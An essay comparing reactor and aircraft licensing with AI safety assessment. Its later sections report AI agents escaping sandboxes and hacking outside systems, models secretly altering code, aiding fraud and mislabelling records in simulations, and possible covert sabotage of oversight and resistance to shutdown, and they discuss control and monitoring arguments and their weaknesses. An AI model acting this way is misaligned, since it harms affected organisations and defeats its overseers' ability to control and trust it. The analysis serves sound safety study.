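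- The applicant has identified the safety features that still need research, and will carry out a programme "reasonably designed" to settle the open questions.
- There is reasonable assurance that the programme will settle them by the latest date given for finishing construction, and that the company can build and run the plant at the site without undue risk to the public.

The permit does not approve the safety of any particular feature unless the applicant asks for such approval. Before issuing an operating licence, the NRC must receive the final report and find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of safety.

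The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable assurance", and the last finding is partly a forecast about research. Small doubts add up, as they do in a safety case. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the company will settle each of ten independent questions in time should be only about 60 per cent sure that it will settle them all. Missing the deadline need not endanger anyone, since the plant can stay shut, but the company might then own a finished reactor that it isn't allowed to run.

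### The doubts about Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, was a "fast breeder", which makes more fuel than it uses by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium with fast-moving neutrons. It would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

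The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and licensed reactors. Its outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had little experience to draw on. Part of the core of a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had melted during a test in November 1955. Nobody had fully established why, under some conditions, its nuclear reaction had sped up as the reactor got hotter, when a safe reactor's reaction should slow down.

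In a letter of 6 June 1956, the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public (quoted in George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker's history *Controlling the Atom*). The committee wanted a clear demonstration that the Idaho reactor's instability could not occur in the new design. It also wanted experiments to show that pieces of a melting core could not fall together and restart the chain reaction, and better evidence that the containment building would survive such an accident. It said it was "impossible to say" whether the answers would come in time for the planned opening.

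Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, told AEC staff that members disagreed about how likely the research was to succeed. He put his own confidence at about 95 per cent and said that some colleagues' was as low as 50. He also wrote that new technology always brings surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety. Further experiments designed to answer known questions were unlikely to reveal these, so he wanted a prototype. The AEC was planning a suitable one, EBR-II, but did not expect it to run until 1959, too late to guide the design of Fermi 1.

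The AEC's staff agreed with the committee about what was unknown, but were more hopeful that the company could find the answers. They recommended a conditional permit, and on 1 August the commissioners approved it by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, acknowledged that the AEC would not normally issue a permit while such questions were unanswered, but he didn't want to delay an important programme.

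More than a month before the advisory committee met, the company had chosen 8 August for its groundbreaking ceremony, and the AEC's chairman had told Congress in June that he would attend. The AEC refused to publish the committee's letter, although the head of its licensing division had already given the company a copy. It released the letter in October, after admitting that it had been wrong to ask a congressional committee to keep the letter confidential.

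### The Supreme Court's answer

Three trade unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. The AEC held hearings and confirmed it in 1959. A year later an appeals court set it aside, ruling that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The company kept building throughout.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the first finding had to cover only a reactor of the "general type" proposed. He reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve seemingly insuperable problems "in the very process of construction itself".

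The unions feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had invested heavily. Brennan replied that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment, and that the company had accepted the risk of losing all of it. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each step.

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought Congress had required the safety finding before construction. He noted the AEC's admission that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant".

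In interpreting the statute, the justices also disagreed about how officials behave under pressure, and neither side offered evidence on that. Spending did grow. The AEC's chairman said in June 1956 that the company had spent $8 million, and TIME's *Nuclear Energy* later put the cost of the finished plant at $85 million.

### A safety feature that melted the fuel

At the bottom of the reactor vessel, a cone-shaped guide directed the sodium up into the core. According to the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016), engineers also intended it to spread out any molten fuel, which would make a new chain reaction less likely. They covered the guide with zirconium plates to protect it from the heat. The plates were therefore part of an answer to one of the committee's questions, and Touran (2022) dates them to 1959, three years after the permit.

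The advisory committee approved operation in November 1964, and the AEC issued a high-power licence the next year. Lochbaum (2013) recounts in *Meltdown Proof* that in June 1966 the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected. By August some readings were up to 47 per cent above the rest. Staff shut the reactor down, moved assemblies around and started it again.

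On 5 October, radiation alarms went off as the operators raised the power, and they shut the reactor down by hand. A zirconium plate had come loose and blocked about 97 per cent of the sodium flowing to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. Early press reports wrongly blamed a beer can left by builders, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The NRC's *Fermi* records no abnormal release to the environment. The reactor restarted nearly four years later and closed for good in 1972. Its engineers did not replace the plates, because further analysis had shown that the accident the plates guarded against could not happen.

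Brooks's warning about trivial details fits this accident closely. The committee's 1956 list of questions could not mention plates that nobody had yet added. The second decision covered the finished design, but the reviewers still missed the danger. Fermi 1 is therefore better evidence about late changes than about deferring proof. If the AEC had demanded a complete design in 1956, the company could still have added the plates afterwards. The accident also does not show that the money already spent influenced the licence.

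The harmless outcome is also only weak evidence that the AEC was right to take the risk. The reactor was producing about 31 megawatts of heat, less than a sixth of what the committee had approved, and the melting stayed within two assemblies. The accident did not test whether the containment would survive the much larger meltdown that had worried the committee. Raising the power slowly probably helped, because operators had time to notice the alarms while there was less heat to remove.

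### The 737 MAX: a hazard assessed too early

Boeing assessed how dangerous the 737 MAX's MCAS function could be, then changed the function. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s despite its larger engines. The first version acted only at high speed, when two different kinds of sensor showed that a manoeuvre was extreme. It could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for the second kind of sensor. A single faulty sensor could then make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

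Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and kept that rating. The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out dependence on one sensor.

The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. The NTSB noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests did not include the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

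A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the hazard assessments had not kept up with the design. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS but key certification engineers did not.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines to instruct pilots on how to stop an unwanted movement of the tail. In December it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. It assumed a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft flying for about 45 years. If each flew 3,300 hours a year, the crash rate would be roughly 20 times the limit of one per billion flight hours.

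The Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

The FAA's estimate was alarming, but it was probably still too low. If the 15 estimated crashes were spread evenly over all those aircraft and years, the few hundred aircraft in service that winter would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of another crash by March, when one happened. One accident isn't enough to tell how far off the estimate was, but the assumption about crews looks like its weakest part.

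### Writing rules for a novel feature

When a new aircraft design includes a feature that the FAA's existing rules do not adequately cover, the agency writes "special conditions" for that type of aircraft. These must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules, and the FAA usually publishes a draft for comment before making them binding. Because the conditions mostly state what the feature must achieve, the FAA can write them while engineers are still designing it.

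In 2007, two years before the Boeing 787 first flew, the FAA issued special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries. One required the design to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. This was a good requirement and described quite well what went wrong in 2013, but the evidence that Boeing had met it was flawed. Boeing's analysis treated overcharging as the only way for a battery to catch fire, whereas NTSB investigators concluded that that year's fire in Boston probably began with a short circuit inside one cell, which then overheated the others. An industry committee had published stricter tests for such batteries in 2008, but the FAA didn't require them for the 787.

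Special conditions also depend on someone recognising that a feature is new. The manufacturer knows its design best, but it also has the most to gain from describing a new feature as familiar. The House committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

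### Kemmerer and the rules in 2026

Nearly 70 years after the AEC approved Fermi 1, the NRC (2026) authorised a construction permit for another sodium-cooled fast reactor, Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming. A TerraPower subsidiary applied for the permit in March 2024, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. The reactor will produce 345 megawatts of electricity, more than three times the output planned for Fermi 1, and can temporarily reach 500 using heat stored in molten salt. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reports that construction started in April. The permit was the first US approval in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

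The NRC had better evidence for this decision than the AEC had in 1956. EBR-II, the reactor that Brooks wanted as a prototype, ran for 30 years. In 1986 its operators switched off the main coolant pumps at full power, with the automatic shutdown disabled, and the reactor's power fell safely on its own. That test addressed the kind of instability that had worried the committee. But Kemmerer will be roughly 20 times as powerful as EBR-II, so the NRC still has to judge how much of the older reactor's record applies.

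The current rules also require more than those of 1956. The earlier version of 50.35, which the Supreme Court quoted, required an applicant to list the missing information and say roughly when it would arrive, but did not require a research programme or a finding that the research would settle the safety questions by a particular date. Under today's wording, the NRC could hardly issue a permit if its own advisers found it "impossible to say" whether the answers would come in time. The deadline is fairly flexible, though, because it depends on the plant's completion date, which the NRC can extend for good cause.

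By May 2026 the NRC had added Part 53, a set of rules designed to suit many kinds of reactor. eCFR's *§ 53.1300 Construction permits* retains the two steps, and the findings required in CustomsMobile's *§ 53.1333* closely follow 50.35. An applicant that has not yet shown that a safety feature will work must provide a plan for the remaining analysis, research and testing. Companies can also apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation but requires much more information at the start.

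For a late addition like Fermi's plates, the most useful provision in Part 53 may be the requirement, in the eCFR version, that the final safety report describe the completed design, including any changes made during construction. This should at least bring such changes to the reviewers' attention. Someone still has to assess the hazards they introduce, such as what the added part could do if it broke loose, or what a stronger control function could do if its sensor failed.

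A second decision protects the public only if the regulator is willing to refuse approval, and US regulators have rarely refused it for a finished reactor. In January 1984 a licensing board denied an operating license to the nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality checks. It was the first such denial, and the NRC licensed the plant later that year after hearing more evidence.

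This record seems to support Douglas, but companies may also fix serious problems, or give up, before they are refused. In the same month, the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio, which was also nearly complete, gave up on running it as a nuclear plant after years of trouble over construction quality. They later converted it to burn coal.

Congress removed one source of pressure in 1974, when it split the AEC and gave reactor licensing to the new NRC. The Department of Energy now helps fund Kemmerer, while the NRC, a separate agency, decides whether it may run. But in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for deciding on new reactors. Kemmerer can stay shut if TerraPower's research runs late, but a late NRC review will put the agency's staff under pressure to decide with questions still open, when the company may already have spent billions.

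## The dispute over judging advanced AI before its design is known

TerraPower could show the NRC a preliminary design for its reactor. Nobody can yet do that for an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, although several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers are almost certain that such a system would kill everyone. Others think the danger is negligible, or that it makes little sense to judge a machine before anyone knows how it will work.

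### The turbojet argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people are judging far too early. In remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, he compared them to someone asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" His argument, put together from several interviews, is this:

- Nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one.
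- Engineers later made turbojets extremely safe by refining them for decades.
- Nobody has invented human-level AI either, and there is no good design for it yet.
- It is therefore premature to say that nobody can make it safe.

This conclusion is only that nobody can yet know the problem is insoluble, so it would hold even if the problem later turned out to be insoluble.

LeCun usually goes further and predicts that mistakes made during development will be small enough to correct. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he ridicules the idea that a slightly flawed system would take over the world as soon as it was switched on, comparing this to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which LeCun said a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering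 mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI development is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

These are safety claims and need their own evidence. One misleading test was enough to lead to disaster with the Comet, and the history of engineering gives little support to the idea that a disaster takes many stupid mistakes.

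### What the history of jet engines supports

LeCun's choice of date slightly weakens his comparison, because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. Engineers of the time already knew from steam turbines that fast-spinning blades can break and fly apart. A critic could have identified that hazard, and the heat of continuously burning fuel, just from what the machine had to do, though not which alloys would survive or how often a blade would fail. Some worries about advanced AI similarly rest on what a system can do. A system that plans better than its operators might find ways around their restrictions, whatever its design.

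LeCun is right that refinement made jet engines reliable. Whittle's first engine raced out of control in a 1937 test because fuel had collected inside it, though nobody was hurt. The German engines that powered the first jet fighters in 1944 often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. But many people died before aviation became safe. TIME added an editor's note to LeCun's interview saying that the trial and error had "resulted in thousands of passenger deaths".

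Those deaths led to safer aircraft because each accident was limited. After the second Comet crash, investigators had wreckage to examine and other Comets to test, and airlines could keep the rest on the ground. Downer's account of aviation's record stresses that later aircraft also stayed similar enough for the lessons to apply. For AI to become safe in the same way, its failures would have to leave people able to investigate and change course, and we can't tell from jet engines whether they will.

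### The argument that AI may allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the worst AI failures would leave nobody alive to learn from them. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They expect training to give such a system strange goals of its own, and expect it to win any conflict with humanity.

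*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the engineering comparisons in the book. Defects in a space probe often show up only after launch, when no technician can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for cases the designers missed, and with a superintelligence the opponent could be the system itself.

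Reviewers disagreed about how much the comparisons prove. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of examples that "don't quite make sense". Transformer's *Book Review* finds five pages on reactors and Chernobyl misplaced, but praises the book's attack on developers who plan to have AI solve the safety problem for them. The book argues that engineers don't talk like that "when they respect the problem". Kraus points out that analogies are easy to answer with other analogies. When Yudkowsky and Soares note that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, cannot copy or improve themselves, Kraus replies that nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, whereas AI has so far grown mostly out of fairly harmless chat assistants.

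Yudkowsky returned to space probes in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, to argue that a mechanism for fixing errors can itself fail. NASA had built the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve how its battery discharged. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

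Yudkowsky's other example from space is Mars Observer, which went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics. Yudkowsky says this knowledge helped a great deal but was not enough.

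But engineers can succeed without a second try. Viking 1 landed safely on Mars at its first attempt and worked there for six years before the fatal update. NASA also survived the loss of Mars Observer, and put copies of most of the spacecraft's instruments on a later probe that reached Mars in 1997. These examples show that having only one attempt makes a project much harder, but not how likely a well-prepared attempt is to fail. Whether a failed AI project would be the last one is a separate question.

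An example with invented numbers illustrates the stakes of that question. Suppose that the first generation of a machine has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that each later generation has half the chance of the one before. By the tenth generation the chance is only about 0.02 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster across all ten generations is about 19 per cent. An industry can continue after an airliner crash and reach the safe tenth generation, but it cannot continue after human extinction, so the 19 per cent is the figure that matters if extinction is the possible disaster.

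### Whether people could learn in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn from weaker AI, but they argue that an AI which developers can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

Kraus answers that they never make clear why there should be such a clean break. If capability grows gradually, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Cheap language models could monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. Job losses, scams and attacks would probably alarm the public long before anyone built a superintelligence, and governments might then act. LeCun similarly said in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields and so cannot suddenly produce a system able to dominate humanity.

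Yudkowsky replies to this in his essay with the example of the fall of France in 1940. The German army came through the Ardennes one battalion at a time, and the French still had no time to rebuild their defences. Gradual change helps only if people can notice a problem, understand it and respond before the next step makes it worse. This seems right, so showing that progress is smooth or jumpy would not settle the dispute. Both sides need to know how much of what developers learn from one system carries over to the next, and how long developers have to apply it. This is the old problem of judging whether a new design is similar enough to earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of it for AI.

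In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that even when AI methods improve quickly, organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. They would rather make society resilient, meaning able to limit harm and recover from it, than base policy on preventing a hypothetical superintelligence.

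Their account fits hospitals and airlines well, but it fits AI companies less well because they can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have trained it. Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from systems that others use. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

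In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that engineers develop AI as they do any technology, in small steps, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it for safety. He finds it hard to believe that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face incident makes this view harder to defend. He told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right, a leading company failed at a basic precaution. He also said the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, but the 737 MAX's MCAS function also did what its specification required.

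The incident still gives the gradualists some support, because people noticed the failure of control, survived it and could study it, as learning in steps requires. Judging whether companies learn enough from such failures requires examining the evidence they publish about each new model.

### Designing for safety from the start

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks developers should not wait for failures before working out how to make AI safe. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he objects to the usual approach of giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue as effectively as it can. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. The machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Russell would instead build machines that aim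 to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what those are, and learn about them from how people behave.

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the uncertainty matters. A machine has a plan with a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of costing her 10. If it acts at once, the expected result is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If the machine lets her decide first, and she knows whether the plan is good or bad, she will stop it whenever it is bad. The expected result rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the machine does better by leaving her in control of the off switch. The advantage shrinks if she often judges badly, and disappears if the machine becomes certain of what she wants, even if it is wrong.

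This partly answers the turbojet argument. Russell reached a conclusion about a whole class of machines without knowing how anyone would build them, much as an engineer in 1930 could have recommended a casing strong enough to catch broken blades. It is much less clear how to make a large neural network reason this way reliably. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is also trying to build in safety from the start. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes LawZero's plan to build an honest AI that can also act as a guardrail for other systems.

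LeCun has moved towards this position. He told TIME that designers could hard-wire objectives so that a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than merely corrected afterwards by fine-tuning (further training). *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* quotes a press release in which his company, AMI Labs, promises systems that are "controllable and safe".

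LeCun's plan depends on a world model, as guaranteed safe AI does. In April 2026 he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A system with a world model could search for actions whose predicted results achieve its goal without breaking any of the rules.

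That would be an improvement over acting blindly, but a wrong prediction could still let a harmful plan through, as it could with the insulin pump. LeCun thinks writing the rules is easier than critics say because it resembles writing laws for people. But legislators can close a loophole after somebody has used it, and that approach again works only if the first failure is survivable.

LeCun and Russell still disagree about when a theory is needed. LeCun expects engineers to learn most of it by building and refining, while Russell wants good reasons to expect safety before anyone builds a very capable machine. Engineering history partly supports both views. Boeing's MCAS, a late remedy for a handling problem, is the sort of trouble Russell wants to avoid. The Comet supports LeCun's view, because De Havilland considered metal fatigue from the beginning but learned what it had missed only when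 the planes crashed.

### Whether the design is still unknown

LeCun said in 2023 that nobody had a good design for superintelligence, and he hasn't changed his mind. He thinks large language models, which today's leading AI systems rely on, are a dead end. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) records his view that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" must come first. At Brown he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level AI.

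Yudkowsky and Soares limit their central claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and LeCun doesn't expect those techniques to produce superintelligence. If he is right, he and his opponents are partly talking about different machines. Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's objections might not apply to a quite different design, but the argument about second tries still would.

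The systems of 2026 make his premise harder to defend. LeCun himself, when he said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces what people already know, made an exception for mathematics and software. That exception is large because those are two of the main skills companies need to build better AI. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about an AI that kills everyone, one sign of the AI's power is that it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. A proof had been made with AI by November 2026, less than a year after Kraus reviewed their book in December 2025.

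No catastrophe followed, which fits the view that AI will pass such milestones one at a time. Kraus had also found it implausible that the fictional AI's makers would do no real safety testing, and real developers do test. But the fictional AI is dangerous because it steals a copy of itself, hides from its makers and starts a pandemic, and a system's mathematical ability is little evidence of whether it would try any of that.

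An assessor today is therefore better placed than a critic in 1930. She is like an engineer in 1944 who has seen jet engines run for 25 hours and has to judge the airliners that will follow. The engineer could learn a good deal from real failures, but would probably not have foreseen cracks spreading from the corners of a cabin window, because that fault depended on how people later used the engines.

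She also has less time. LeCun said airliners took "decades of fine tuning", but AI companies now replace their best models within months, sometimes weeks, so each one has only a short record. If current techniques lead to human-level AI, the design is partly known but changes often. If they don't, the 1930 comparison still holds for the final system, and we can learn less about it from today's models.

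### Research, confidence and permission to build

The turbojet argument gives good reason to continue safety research, because claims that safety is impossible are premature. It gives much less reason to postpone that research until a design exists. Some early work might prove useless, as a detailed study of turbojet bearings would have been in 1930. But developers can already work on containing agents, monitoring them and keeping them willing to accept shutdown, and this work should be useful for many designs.

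Not knowing the design weakens the case for confidence on both sides. Kraus writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun can't consistently dismiss Yudkowsky's estimate because the design is unknown and then present his own as if the design were known.

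The method that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments shows what some doubt would do to each. Suppose that each man's argument has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and LeCun would surely put the second one much lower. Yudkowsky's estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.91.

If LeCun's argument implies no risk at all when it is sound, his estimate becomes

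0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The same doubt turns a claim of no risk into a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, but it barely changes the pessimist's practical conclusion. An assurance of safety has to rule out even small probabilities of disaster, which an argument for caution doesn't have to do. Ignorance about the design therefore weakens the case for going ahead more than the case for caution, even though both sides share it, but it doesn't make disaster likely. With no evidence about a design, an assessor is left with her prior belief, and Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 per cent needs as much support as any other extreme estimate.

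A government may allow a system to be built without being confident that it is safe, so permission to build is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. LeCun said in 2023 that it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". US reactor law falls between these positions, with one decision before construction and another before operation.

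That arrangement works for reactors because an unfinished reactor with no fuel can't melt down. Building and running are much harder to separate for AI. Developers have to run a model to train and test it, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were supposed to be confined to sandboxes when they did it. Permission to build a very capable model is therefore also permission to run it, at least inside the company. A regulator who copied the reactor rules would have to ask for evidence about containment before training began. The regulator could also limit how far each new model went beyond the last, as the AEC did when it made Fermi 1's operators raise the reactor's power in steps.

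## The evidence developers now offer that their AI models are safe

AI companies decide whether to use a new model soon after training it, so they have to argue for its safety without a long service record. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a good security firm says it is safe (deference).

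### Four arguments and how each one ends

A developer who argues from inability claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction on it. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways the model or its users might cause one. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the team designs safer "proxy tasks" that a model capable of the dangerous version should also be able to do. To find out whether a model could support itself on the internet, for example, testers might ask it to open an account on a website that pays for small jobs. If the model fails even after extra training on human demonstrations, the developer infers that it could not carry out the full plan. Users often find ways to make a model perform better after its release, so the developer should also show that it fails at much easier versions of the task.

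This argument can give strong assurance about a weak model, but it stops holding as models improve. Clymer and colleagues reason that a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In March 2024 they wrote that AI systems were unable to escape to an unmonitored server. That was no longer safe to assume after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

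In a control argument, developers accept that the model could do harm but claim that safeguards, such as isolating the model, monitoring it and limiting its access, would stop it. The evidence comes from exercises in which a red team assumes the worst about the model and tries to defeat the safeguards. The result holds only while the model is no better than the red team at defeating them, and only if the safeguards in use are the ones the team tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online.

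Developers who argue from trustworthiness claim that a model would behave well even where it could do harm. They test its behaviour in many situations and give reasons to expect the same behaviour in use. The argument fails if real use differs too much from the tests, or if some rare, untested input makes the model behave very badly. It also fails if the model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

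In July 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations of high-stakes office work in which models from several companies secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled records. The researchers chose these cases because the models misbehaved in them, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they do.

Deference means relying on an AI adviser's opinion that another AI system is safe. The developer needs evidence that the adviser judges safety at least as well as human experts do, and a separate argument that it is trustworthy. An adviser with the same training as the system it reviews may have the same faults. Nobody relies on deference alone yet, although Anthropic now publishes its risk assessment together with Claude's review of it.

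Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three.

### Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts to combine such arguments. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable system that Anthropic uses only internally. One part deals with misaligned models, which roughly means models whose internal processing would lead them to act unethically, illegally or against the principles their developer wrote for them. Anthropic considers whether such a model could use its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. The report lists eight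 ways the model could do this, such as deliberately doing poor safety research or tampering with the training data of future models.

Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds and breaks the risk from each kind into three factors:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Its judgements are in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
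|---|---|---|
| Known from behaviour already seen | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which would let a model deliberately undermine the people and tools overseeing it without leaving noticeable signs. Anthropic's evidence is that in tests the models are poor at complicated reasoning they don't write down and at disguising their actions. If the claim is true, the lack of signs of serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. If it is false, the company could be wrong about several factors at once, because a model able to hide its faults would also be harder for safeguards to stop.

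So an argument that seems to be about trustworthiness and control depends on an inability argument, and it will weaken as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

Anthropic has become less reassuring about its models over the past year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. In August it called the risk "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

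The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's claims still support a risk rating of "very low". The company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the choice, which seems right because the overall risk has to include the chance that the argument is wrong.

However, "low" does not specify a rate. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of a limit on the probability of catastrophe while a system is in use. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic's "low" is above or below that limit, or whether two of the company's staff would mean the same thing by the word.

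Mowshowitz mainly objects to the list of eight pathways. Anthropic treats the list as sufficient, but its staff wrote it and then prepared for what was on it, so their success against those eight is little evidence that they could handle a pathway they left out. He also doubts that the company would notice trouble in time, because it did not discover the incidents in its security tests until it searched old records.

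The details of that search partly support him. In July Anthropic reported three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The scan missed some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

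That is a thorough search, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of it. A search with an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's argument also requires monitoring that catches harmful behaviour before it succeeds, and the January incident took seven months to come to light.

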